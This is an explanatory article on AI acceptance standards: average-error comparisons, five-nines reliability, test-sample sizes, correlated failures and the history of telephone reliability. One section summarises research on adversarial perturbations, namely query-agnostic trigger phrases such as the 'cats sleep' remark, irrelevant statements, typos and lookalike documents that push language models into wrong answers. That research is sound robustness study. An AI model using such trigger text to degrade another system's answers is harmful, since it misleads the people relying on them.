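# Why "better than a human on average" is not enough to accept an AI system, and what "five nines" reliability targets add

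## Average error, rare severe failure and the counting of nines

Organisations often decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is good enough for a task by comparing it with people. Under the average-human rule, an organisation may use the system once its average error rate is below that of people doing the same task. Kahn (2025), in *Companies want AI to be better than the average human*, calls this the standard most companies use and reports that the news agency Reuters has committed itself to it. Kahn, who edits AI coverage at *Fortune*, was writing about a round table in Oxford and cites no survey, so "most" is an informed impression.

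A better average is not enough because some mistakes do more harm than others. In Kahn's example, an AI could find more abnormalities in medical scans than doctors do on average and still miss more of the most aggressive cancers. The oil company BP had a related worry about a model that beat the average human grade on the company's safety exam. In fields where failure has serious consequences, engineers often set a numerical target instead. The best known is "five nines", or 99.999% success, which allows one failure in 100,000 and is a thousand times stricter than a 1% error rate. But this target still treats every failure alike, and checking that a system meets it takes hundreds of thousands of test cases.

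The average-human rule has merit, because an organisation that waits for a flawless machine continues to accept human mistakes. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) notes that users often expect lower error rates from AI systems than from people. Judging both by the same standard is a sensible and easy check on that habit. Whether it leads to the less harmful choice depends on the mix of errors, which an average leaves out.

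### Expected harm

The average error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases, a figure that treats every error alike. Severity is how much harm a failure does, as distinct from how often it happens. A tail failure is one that is rare but far more harmful than the typical one. (The "tail" is the thin end of a probability distribution; *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to risk concepts for AI researchers, defines tail risk along the same lines.)

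Expected harm combines frequency and severity. For each kind of error, multiply the probability $p$ by the severity $s$, then add up the products:

$$H = p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + \dots$$

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), but it doesn't specify how to combine them. The usual method is to multiply them.

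Suppose people and an AI each handle 100,000 cases, and a severe error does 100 units of harm while any other error does 1.

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Average error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Severe errors (100 units each) | 20 | 200 |
| Other errors (1 unit each) | 1,980 | 800 |
| Total harm | 3,980 | 20,800 |

The AI makes half as many errors and does about five times the harm. An organisation that follows the average-human rule would approve it.

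This result depends on how harmful severe errors are and how many of them the AI makes. If a severe error does $c$ units of harm instead of 100, people do $1{,}980 + 20c$ units in total and the AI does $800 + 200c$. The totals are equal when $c$ is about 6.6. Below that, the AI does less harm even though it makes ten times as many severe errors, so the average-human rule gives the right answer in this example when the worst mistake is only a few times as bad as an ordinary one. The rule also gives the right answer if the same share of errors is severe for the AI as for people, which is one in a hundred. The AI would then make 10 severe errors and, at 100 units each, do 1,990 units of harm in total, half the human total. At that severity, the AI does less harm than people as long as no more than 30 of its 1,000 errors are severe.

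The choice of weights can therefore reverse a verdict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the safety of AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1.0, only four times as much. If ordinary errors in the example count as low-severity and severe ones as high-severity, people total 515 and the AI totals 400, so the AI looks safer. The paper's separate measure of severity would still show the problem, because the average violation scores about 0.26 for people and 0.40 for the AI. The paper also leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because averaging it with other qualities could hide a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other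 1%.

Expected harm also has a weakness, because it treats one error of severity 100 as equal to a hundred errors of severity 1. That suits an insurer with many small policies better than a chemical plant that a single explosion would close. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* treats the risk of a permanent catastrophe as infinite, so expected harm can no longer be used to tell a good system from a bad one. It is still useful to keep reducing the probability of catastrophe, and the paper measures that progress in nines.

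### Nines and their unit of exposure

The number of nines in a success rate is how many nines it starts with, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.999% is five. For rates in between, the formula is $k = -\log_{10}(1-r)$, where $r$ is the success rate and $k$ is the number of nines.

| Success rate | Nines | One failure in | Failures per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
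| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Nines are logarithmic, so equal gains in percentage points can add very different numbers of nines. In an exercise from the AI Safety Book's *Nines of Reliability*, improving from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 nines, while improving from 98% to 99% adds 0.301, about 25 times as much, because it halves the failure rate.

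Those are the success rates of the people and the AI in the severity example. The AI is 0.3 nines better when all errors are counted. But people avoid severe errors in 99.98% of cases (3.7 nines) and the AI in 99.8% (2.7 nines), so the AI is one nine worse on the errors that cause most of the harm. Anyone reporting a count of nines should therefore state which failures it covers.

A five-nines target over all errors would solve the problem in the example. It allows an average of one error in 100,000 cases, and even if that error is severe, it does 100 units of harm, compared with 3,980 for people. But this works only if there is a limit to how much harm one error can do. If the AI's one remaining error is a kind that people never make and does 10,000 units of harm, people are still the safer choice, even with a 2% error rate.

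A count of nines is also meaningless without a unit of exposure, such as a decision, a task, a mile or an hour. The mathematics magazine Plus makes this point about the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. One micromort a day is 365 times the risk of one micromort a year, though both are "one in a million". If a hypothetical driving system makes ten decisions a second, five nines per decision means it fails on average once in 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours of driving. Five nines per hour means it fails on average once in 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years of continuous driving.

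Designers of protective equipment, such as an emergency shutdown, measure reliability per demand, meaning each time the equipment is needed to stop a hazard. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes how safety engineers set a target "safety integrity level" in terms of the probability of failure on demand. Telephone engineers measured availability, the share of time a service is working, whether or not its answers are right.

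Converting reliability figures between units also takes care. If a task consists of 100 decisions and one bad decision can spoil it, five nines per decision comes to about three nines per task ($0.99999^{100} \approx 0.999$), provided the failures are independent. If they cluster in a few difficult tasks, more tasks will succeed.

### How many trials a target needs

A system that has never failed in testing may still fail in use, and there is a simple formula for how often. Surgeons know it from Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, who takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Let $p$ now be the probability of failure in one trial. The probability of no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ makes a clean run unlikely, so look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

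$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The approximation is good even for small samples. At $n = 20$ it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%.

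Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were still compatible with such harm in 4 in 1,000 patients or even 12 in 100.

For five nines, $p$ is 0.00001, and the rule requires 300,000 failure-free trials (299,572 by the exact formula). At 99% confidence, the number rises to about 460,000. Each further nine of reliability multiplies the number of trials by ten. If an expert needs one minute to check each answer, checking 300,000 answers takes 5,000 hours.

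The 95% means that a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that an approved system is good. The test can also reject systems that meet the target. In a test for five nines, a system with exactly five nines has a 5% chance of passing, and one with six nines has about a 74% chance. Developers who expect to pass therefore need a system much better than the target.

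For comparison, assessors of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a target failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand, or four nines, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). Showing with 99% confidence that a system meets this target takes about 46,000 independent demands without a failure. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini look back over twenty years on their work about software for the most critical uses, where they had concluded that even testing combined with other evidence, such as good engineering practice and redundant design, would often fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

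A failure during the test raises the number of trials needed. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets out the exact binomial calculation for medical trials. This calculation replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so demonstrating five nines takes roughly 470,000 trials in all with one failure and 630,000 with two. These totals assume that the system is unchanged. If its developers repair the fault, they have a new system, and the count of failure-free trials restarts from zero unless they can show by other means that the repair broke nothing else.

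A large number of successful tests can be weak evidence of reliability if the tests are not independent. Suppose a tester asks an AI 3,000 questions a hundred times each, and it gives the same correct answer to each question every time. That makes 300,000 successful runs but only 3,000 independent trials, enough for three nines. Failures make the problem worse when an assessor suspects that the tests are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) is deliberately cautious and takes the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with the assessor's assumptions. In some of its scenarios, a few failures reduce confidence in the target to zero, and no number of later successes restores it.

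The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. A system might fail once in a million routine cases and once in a thousand unusual ones. If unusual cases make up 0.1% of the test, the overall failure rate is about one in 500,000, well below the five-nines limit of one in 100,000. If they make up 5% of cases after deployment, the rate rises to about one in 20,000, even though the system has not changed. Such shifts are common. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of social media posts and gets worse as slang evolves. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time for this reason.

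Even a representative sample provides little information about rare conditions. If emergencies are one case in a hundred, 300,000 random trials contain about 3,000 of them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. For the 3,000 emergencies, the rule supports a bound no tighter than one failure in 1,000.

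### Failures that happen together

Failures are independent when one does not make another more likely. A common-cause failure is a single fault that makes many copies or components fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail at once only one time in ten billion. If a single weakness defeats all ten, they will all fail together one time in ten. The same holds for a person working with an AI, a case that *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) discusses. If the person catches 80% of hazards and the AI catches 70%, together they miss 6% when their misses are independent, but 20% when the AI overlooks everything that the person overlooks. Software is especially prone to common-cause failures because, as Khlaaf distinguishes them, software failures are systematic, while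 hardware failures can be random. A worn part fails in one machine, but a flaw in a program is present in every copy. A thousand employees with a 2% error rate will mostly go wrong on different cases, but a thousand copies of one model can all go wrong on the same kind of case on the same day.

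## An AI that passed BP's safety engineering exam

Simon Robinson, the executive editor of Reuters, said at the Oxford round table that any AI tool Reuters uses in producing news must meet the average-human rule. Translation software has met it, and Reuters now uses the software to translate stories.

At the same event, Utham Ali, BP's global responsible AI officer, said the company wanted to know whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could advise its safety and reliability engineers. In one experiment, BP gave a model the exam that all its safety engineers must pass. The model scored 92%, well above the pass mark and better than the average person who takes the test. BP's team wondered how often people would have missed the questions behind the other 8%, and why the model had missed them. They had no way to find out why, and they lacked the confidence to deploy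 the model in work where a mistake can be catastrophic.

Ali did not name the model, and Kahn's article leaves out the number of questions, the pass mark and the human scores. The number of questions matters because a short exam measures ability only roughly. If the model answered 46 of 50 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on similar questions would be 81% to 97%. With the same percentage score on 200 questions, the interval would be 87% to 95%. If engineers averaged 88%, neither exam would be long enough to show that the model's true success rate was higher.

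### What the 92% leaves open

Two models can score 92% on a 100-question exam and pose very different risks. One might miss eight questions about inspection deadlines, while the other misses eight about how to isolate a pressurised pipe before opening it. If every question carries the same mark, the exam score, like the average error rate in the severity example, doesn't show how serious the mistakes are.

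If BP has kept past candidates' exam papers, it could easily compare them with the model's answers to see whether engineers miss the same questions. If the model misses what most engineers miss, it adds little new danger, but it also gives little help where engineers need it most. If it misses questions that nearly every engineer gets right, a colleague would probably notice the mistake, but BP's procedures may contain no safeguard against it because nobody has needed one.

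An exam also covers only a sample of what an engineer has to know. Examiners accept a good mark as evidence that the engineer knows the rest because they have long experience of what people who know one thing tend to know as well. Someone who can calculate the capacity of a relief valve almost certainly knows what the valve is for. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, which Kahn likens to aliens that are brilliant at some things but don't understand them as a person would.

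Engineers can't always explain their mistakes either, and BP employs them anyway. But an examiner can question an engineer who gave a wrong answer, and BP can learn from decades of accident reports what sort of mistakes engineers make. If BP knew why the model failed, it could predict where else the model would fail. Otherwise, BP would have to rely on testing, and testing for rare failures takes a very large number of cases.

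### Whether the score survives rewording

An exam tests one wording of each question. A plant engineer would word it differently, make typing mistakes and perhaps paste in a mostly irrelevant maintenance log. Kahn mentions an experiment on mathematics problems as a sign that these differences matter.

In that experiment, *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) looked for phrases that would make DeepSeek R1 fail on any problem without changing what the problem asked. R1 is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Because R1 is slow and expensive to run, the researchers searched on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. They started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 already got wrong. For each of the other 1,618, a third model proposed up to 20 modifications, and in 574 cases one of them made V3 fail. Of those 574 modified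 problems, 114 also made R1 fail. When the researchers then checked by hand, only 60% of the modified problems still meant the same as the originals.

The researchers took three phrases that fit any problem from the successful attacks: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They added these phrases to 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from a baseline of 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as failed if R1 answered wrongly after any of the three phrases. A smaller model trained on R1's output reached 8%, about 2.8 times its baseline.

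The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Kahn repeats a claim from the paper's abstract that the phrase about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. In the paper's detailed results, that phrase on its own leaves R1's error rate unchanged and multiplies the smaller model's by 1.24. The question about 175 did double R1's error rate, but it is a misleading hint, and hints can mislead people too. The combined figure is also doubtful, because three phrases give the model three chances to go wrong. A model that errs at random 1.5% of the time would fail at least once in three attempts on 4.4% of problems ($1 - 0.985^3$), with no added phrase at all. The paper describes its baseline as a rate over ten runs per problem, which doesn't settle whether it allows for this. (These figures are from the first version, of March 2025. Rajeev and colleagues revised the paper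 that July.)

Later experiments with newer models used other kinds of added text. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, from March 2026, reruns a 2024 test by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They had added an irrelevant numerical statement to school maths problems, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. In the rerun, on GPT-4o and two newer Claude models, scores at first fell by a similar amount. Then another AI model checked the 945 added statements and kept only 117 as truly irrelevant. On those problems, scores fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Many of the other statements were ambiguous. If a problem mentions that three of a player's baskets were later ruled to be worth two points each instead of three, a sensible reader might well change the total. The large drop therefore came mostly from bad questions. Still, 117 problems are too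 few to rule out a three-percentage-point increase in errors, which is as large as the increase Rajeev and colleagues reported for R1.

A larger experiment found that a model's average accuracy can stay steady while its accuracy on individual questions changes considerably. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks, and ran each question 20 times with the strings and 20 times without. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, because some questions became harder and others easier, and the changes cancelled out. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, its success rate fell by 4 to 12 points, after a correction for chance. On one benchmark, the older GPT-5.4 lost 2 points overall but 26 on the worst-affected tenth. These results are for models with reasoning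 switched off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning made the effect smaller but did not remove it. A model could therefore score 92% on two versions of BP's exam and miss different questions each time.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that fillers such as "um" hardly matter, while a mistyped letter in one word in ten cut GPT-5.4's average score on four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning switched on, the score fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%, so reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. Their explanation is that a model reads text in familiar chunks, and a typo breaks a word into odd fragments that draw attention away from the rest of the question. The test of GPT-5.4 used only 100 questions per benchmark. On the arithmetic problems, damaged numbers contributed most to the failures, and a mistyped number could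 mislead a person too.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to BP's intended use. It tested models with documents that resembled useful material but did not help with the task. A plant's files are full of these documents, including superseded procedures and reports on neighbouring units. Over eleven sets of tasks, the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, fell from 77.8 to 48.0 with the lookalike documents, but only to 70.8 with random ones. These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores, but the ordinary average also fell from 80 to 57 with the lookalike documents.

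None of these experiments used safety engineering questions, so they can't show how far BP's 92% score would fall. But they suggest a better exam, which would ask each question in several wordings, attach realistic paperwork, and give credit only when the model is right every time.

### One model at a thousand sites

An exam compares one model with one engineer, but a company that adopts the model may use it everywhere. Suppose 1,000 sites face the same question, and each has an engineer who independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. On average, 100 sites get it wrong, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 9.5$. More than 150 sites would get it wrong on fewer than one question in a million.

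Now suppose every site uses the same model, which misses 8% of questions and gives the same answer everywhere. The average falls to 80 wrong answers per question, so the model is preferable under the average-human rule. But all 1,000 sites are now wrong together on 8% of questions and right on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of about 271 wrong answers per question.

Real engineers are not fully independent, since they went through the same training and passed the same exam. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two sites' errors, $p$ the error rate and $n$ the number of sites, the standard deviation is

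$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

For the engineers, a correlation of only 0.05 raises the figure from 9.5 to 68. Copies of a model are not perfectly correlated either, because each site would supply its own documents and wording, and the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that this alone would change some answers. The real gap is therefore smaller than the one between 9.5 and 271, but it is likely still large.

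Whether this matters depends on how the harm from errors adds up. If each wrong answer does the same harm regardless of what happens at other sites, the model is the better choice, with 80 errors to the engineers' 100. Simultaneous errors do more harm when sites supply one another or share emergency crews and spare parts. They are also harder to notice, because no site has the right answer. With engineers, about 900 sites would have it, and a visiting inspector or a call to a colleague could pass it on to the others. But once BP discovers the model's mistake, it can correct it everywhere at once, whereas it would have to find and retrain the 100 engineers one by one.

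Buying models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

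Some of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. The figures also cover only questions that both models missed, so they don't measure how often two models fail together. A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer to measuring that. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates, so the gap may overstate the models' shared error.

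Zhang and colleagues found no such overlap in the mistakes that irrelevant text causes. On two benchmarks, the questions on which one model got worse did not predict the questions on which another did (the average correlation was 0.00). A second model should therefore be good at catching these mistakes, but worse at catching misconceptions that models share. It is also unreliable at grading other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

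### An engineer with an AI adviser

BP meant the model to advise its engineers, who would still make the decisions. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* argues for the same arrangement in laboratories, where models had been rated unsafe on a benchmark because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. As the earlier example showed, an AI that misses 30% of hazards can still cut a person's misses from 20% to 6%. The gain is larger when the person is tired. Someone who misses 50% of hazards on a night shift would miss 15% with the same AI. The paper also cites clinical research that measured such a benefit, with AI support cutting diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

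The 6%, though, rests on an assumption of independence that nobody has measured. If $a$ and $b$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, the share of hazards that both miss is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With miss rates of 20% and 30%, a correlation of 0.3 between the engineer's misses and the AI's raises the share of hazards that both miss from 6% to 11.5%. The AI doesn't get tired, which is a good reason to expect a low correlation for lapses of attention. The correlation could be much higher for hazards missing from the manuals, if the AI and the engineer both learned the subject from similar texts.

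The multiplication also assumes that one warning is enough. That is reasonable for a hazard, because the engineer can stop and check whenever they or the AI notice one. It doesn't work for a question such as how long to purge a tank, where the two may give different answers and the engineer has to choose. Suppose the engineer is wrong 10% of the time and the AI 8%, independently. Both are wrong in 0.8% of cases, and exactly one is wrong in 16.4%. If the engineer can't tell who is right and tosses a coin, the final error rate is 9%, worse than the AI alone. Nearly all the benefit of the advice depends on the engineer recognising a bad answer.

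An engineer who comes to trust the AI may stop looking for hazards independently. Let $d$ be the share of cases in which this happens. The miss rate is the AI's 30% in those cases and the joint rate of 6% in the rest, so the overall miss rate is $0.06 + 0.24d$. If $d$ is above 58%, this exceeds the 20% miss rate of an engineer with no AI, and using the AI makes the site less safe.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* calls uncritical deference the most dangerous case, but it contains no experiment on how often people defer. Its closest evidence is a survey in which over 30% of researchers expressed moderate to high trust in current models' suggestions. Survey answers are weak evidence of how people behave at work, and some of that trust may be justified. BP could measure deference directly by giving engineers practice cases in which some of the AI's advice is deliberately wrong and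 counting how often they follow the wrong advice.

Engineers' deference to a model is harder to notice when the model is more accurate. An engineer with a 10% error rate who copies a model with an 8% error rate improves on average, so a company that tracks only average error would see no problem. But if engineers at all 1,000 sites copy the model, they all make the same errors it does. The company is again either right at every site or wrong at every site, even though it still pays 1,000 people to check.

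### Where the average-human rule is enough

The rule works much better for translation at Reuters. Most translation errors are probably awkward phrases or slightly wrong words, and a typical machine error is likely to do about as much harm as a typical human one. An editor or reader who knows the language can spot a mistake, and the agency can publish a correction. Reuters also handles enough text to measure both error rates precisely, on the same stories its translators would otherwise have translated. Under these conditions, the system that makes fewer errors very likely does less harm, and insisting on five nines would only keep the more error-prone method in use.

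In Robinson's wording, the Reuters commitment is also milder than the average-human rule. It bars tools that don't beat people, but editors may still turn down one that does, and for some stories they might want to. If a translation drops the word "not" from a central bank's statement or adds a zero to a death toll, readers may act on it before any correction appears. Kahn gives no figures on how often software or people make such mistakes. Reuters could keep the rule for ordinary copy and have a person check numbers, names and negations in stories that could move markets or put someone in danger.

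## Telephone exchanges and the origin of five nines

The five nines target comes from telephone engineering, where one fault in an exchange could cut off tens of thousands of people at once. It would be an odd target for translation software.

In the early 1960s the Bell System, which ran most American telephones, was developing an electronic exchange called the No. 1 ESS. *No. 1 ESS* (Keister, Ketchledge and Vaughan, 1964) explained that the new exchange had a single fast processor for up to 65,000 lines, so the whole exchange would stop if the processor failed. In older exchanges, several control units shared the work, and losing one only reduced the number of calls the exchange could handle.

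Their colleagues Downing, Nowak and Tuomenoksa (1964), in *No. 1 ESS Maintenance Plan*, therefore set two objectives, which they chose to compete with the exchanges already in service. The new exchange should be down for no more than two hours in its 40-year life, and it should mishandle no more than 0.02% of calls. Forty years is about 350,640 hours, so the first objective means an availability of

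$$1-\frac{2}{350{,}640}\approx 0.999994$$

or 99.9994%. That allows three minutes of downtime a year, a little stricter than five nines, which allows 5.3 minutes. The objective for calls was much looser, at 3.7 nines. An exchange working at its full capacity of 100,000 calls an hour could mishandle 20 of them every hour and still meet it.

Nobody seems sure how 99.999% became the standard. For *Carrier Grade*, a 2006 trade article, Greene and Lancaster asked telecoms experts about its origin, and some replied that there was no such requirement. They think it probably began in specifications for single pieces of equipment, and that engineers later applied it to whole networks. By 2006 it was a real target, because managers' performance reviews often depended on it. But companies disagreed about what counted as downtime, and Greene and Lancaster describe one operations centre that excluded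 scheduled maintenance. Computer makers took up the figure too. A slide in USENIX's *ACME* lists Cisco, HP, Microsoft and Sun among the companies advertising it, and notes that HP's guarantee held only "in certain pre-defined, pre-tested customer environments".

### Chains and duplicates

Engineers define availability as the mean time between failures (MTBF) divided by that time plus the mean time to repair (MTTR):

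$$A=\frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF}+\text{MTTR}}$$

MTBF here means the average time a unit runs before it fails. Suppose a processor runs for 1,200 hours between failures and takes two hours to repair. Its availability is 1,200/1,202, or 99.83%, and it will be down for about 580 hours in 40 years.

Repairing faults faster improves availability as much as making them rarer. If repairs take two hours, a single unit needs to run for about 23 years between failures to reach five nines, but if they take two minutes, 139 days is enough. To speed up repairs, Bell's engineers wrote programs to test a faulty unit, compiled "dictionaries" that translated the test results into the fault's location, and put the components on plug-in boards.

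A telephone call also needs many parts to work at the same time. If the parts fail independently and the system needs all of them, the system's availability is the product of the parts' availabilities. If the system has two copies of a part and needs only one, it fails only when both are down, and the probability of that is the product of each copy's probability of being down. The table starts with a part that has three nines.

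| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime a year |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Ten different parts, all needed | 99.0% | 87 hours |
| Two copies of one part, either sufficient | 99.9999% | 32 seconds |
| Ten different parts, each with a duplicate | 99.999% | 5.3 minutes |

The chain of ten parts has one fewer nine than each part alone, and duplicating every part brings the chain up to five nines. Bell's engineers used the same arithmetic. The processor that is down 0.166% of the time has a $0.00166^2$ chance of being down at the same time as its duplicate. That is about one hour in 40 years, half the allowance for the whole exchange. But the engineers had little experience with the new transistors, and estimated that the processor might run for anywhere from 360 to 1,800 hours between failures. At 360 hours, the pair would be down for about 11 hours in 40 years.

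These figures assume that the two copies fail independently. Suppose 1% of each part's downtime in the table comes from faults that stop both copies together. The pair is then down for 5.8 minutes a year instead of 32 seconds, which reduces its availability by a whole nine.

The exchange's two processors ran in step, and special circuits continually compared their results. A broken transistor in one processor would produce a mismatch, but a mistake in the program might not, because both processors ran the same one.

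Toy (1978), in *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors*, reported that hardware accounted for only 20% of the downtime that Bell's processors caused. Software errors accounted for 15%, and staff mistakes, such as pulling a circuit board from the working processor while repairing the spare, for about 30%. The largest share, 35%, came from recovery failures, in which the exchange did not detect a fault or could not isolate the faulty unit.

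### The AT&T outage of 15 January 1990

AT&T's long-distance network had 114 large switches, of a model called the 4ESS. In mid-December 1989, AT&T updated the software in all of them, so that they could reach a backup signalling network more quickly if the main one had problems. (The signalling network carries messages about calls, separately from the calls themselves.) The update contained a mistake. AT&T explained what happened next in a technical report, which Kemp (1990) posted online as *AT&T Crash Statement*:

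1. At about 2:30 p.m. on 15 January, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and began a routine recovery, which stopped new calls for four to six seconds. It sent messages asking other switches to hold their calls, and they marked it as out of service.
2. New York recovered and began sending calls again. On receiving the first one, a processor in each connected switch began to update its record to show that New York was back.
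3. Because of the software mistake, this processor was vulnerable for several seconds. If two call messages from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged its data.
4. The processor shut down to restart, and its duplicate took over. A second pair of closely spaced messages then knocked out the duplicate, which cut the switch off from the signalling network.

The failure spread because a switch that recovered from step 4 was in the same position as New York in step 2. It began to send out the calls that had built up, and the burst of messages brought down its neighbours, which then brought down theirs in the same way (Burke, 1995). *All Circuits are Busy Now*, which Burke wrote as a student, traces the mistake to one misplaced "break" instruction in a C program. When a second message arrived too soon, the instruction made the program skip the steps for handling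 it and go on to a later task, which overwrote data the switch needed.

Standard repairs didn't work, so engineers stabilised the network by suspending signalling on the backup links, which reduced the message load. They cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m. and went back to the old software the next day.

AT&T said that customers dialled 148 million calls that day and that 83 million, or 56%, went through (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*). The other 65 million probably include many repeated attempts, since AT&T also said that traffic was lighter than on a normal Monday. Burke puts the number of blocked calls at over 50 million. Nine hours with half the calls failing is equivalent to about four and a half hours of total outage, or 90 years of Bell's old allowance of three minutes a year.

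Duplication gave no protection because the second processor had the same mistake in its program and received the same kind of traffic seconds later. The recovery process triggered this common-cause failure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990), AT&T's chairman acknowledged that the fault appeared to lie in a feature meant to add redundancy.

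A month of successful operation didn't reveal the fault either. From mid-December to 15 January, the 114 switches ran the new software for about 80,000 switch-hours without a major problem. If those hours had been independent trials, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below one per 27,000 switch-hours. But the combination of a recovering switch and closely timed messages hadn't yet occurred, and when it did, the failure spread from switch to switch in a single afternoon.

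Customers had a more independent backup in the networks of AT&T's rivals, MCI and Sprint, but AT&T's operators at first refused to give callers the access codes.

The outage was exceptional, and automatic recovery usually worked well for telephone users. Kuhn (1997), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied reports of outages that each affected more than 30,000 customers between April 1992 and March 1994. About half the software in a telephone switch was for detecting and correcting errors, and software failures caused only 2% of the customer-minutes of downtime. Still, 31 of the 44 software failures happened in recovery mode.

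Kuhn also says that the American network's availability averaged better than 99.999%, which is hard to reconcile with his table. Excluding overloads, which he treats as expected, the outages total about 9.6 billion customer-minutes over two years. Five nines allows each customer 10.5 minutes of downtime in that period, so the network would have needed about 900 million customers to meet that target, several times the US population. He must have calculated availability in some other way. One possibility, which University College London's *Ten 9s Availability Internet* mentions, is to count an exchange as broken only when a certain share of its lines is unusable.

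### Error budgets and the cost of another nine

Companies that run online services use this kind of target to decide when to release new features. A team sets a service-level objective, such as 99.9% availability over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, which comes to 43 minutes of downtime or, if the team counts requests, 10,000 failures in ten million. While some of the budget is left, the team can release features, even though each release might break something. When the budget runs out, the team stops releasing features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

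Each further nine divides the allowed downtime by ten and changes what is needed to stay within it. Three nines allows 43 minutes a month, so an alarm can wake an engineer, who may have time to find and fix the fault. Four nines allows 4.3 minutes, too little for most repairs by hand. Five nines allows 26 seconds, so the service has to detect a fault and switch to a duplicate automatically. That requires more recovery software, which can fail in its own ways, as AT&T found. The service also needs more reliable suppliers. *Five Nine Problems*, an engineer's essay, points out that a service can't exceed four nines if it relies on a product with four nines of uptime.

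A lower target is right when the extra uptime would cost more than it is worth to users. Kuhn reports that Bellcore, the local telephone companies' research organisation, set an availability objective of only 99.93% for local networks, which allows about six hours of downtime a year. Overloads caused 44% of the downtime in his study, and larger networks could have prevented most of it, but customers would have had to pay for lines and switches that stood idle on ordinary days. *Five Nine Problems* argues that an online bank in the United States could manage with 90% availability if its downtime was predictable, because most banks there don't process transfers at weekends. A lower target makes no sense where an interruption of a few seconds can kill someone, as in some aircraft control software.

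### AI services that are available and wrong

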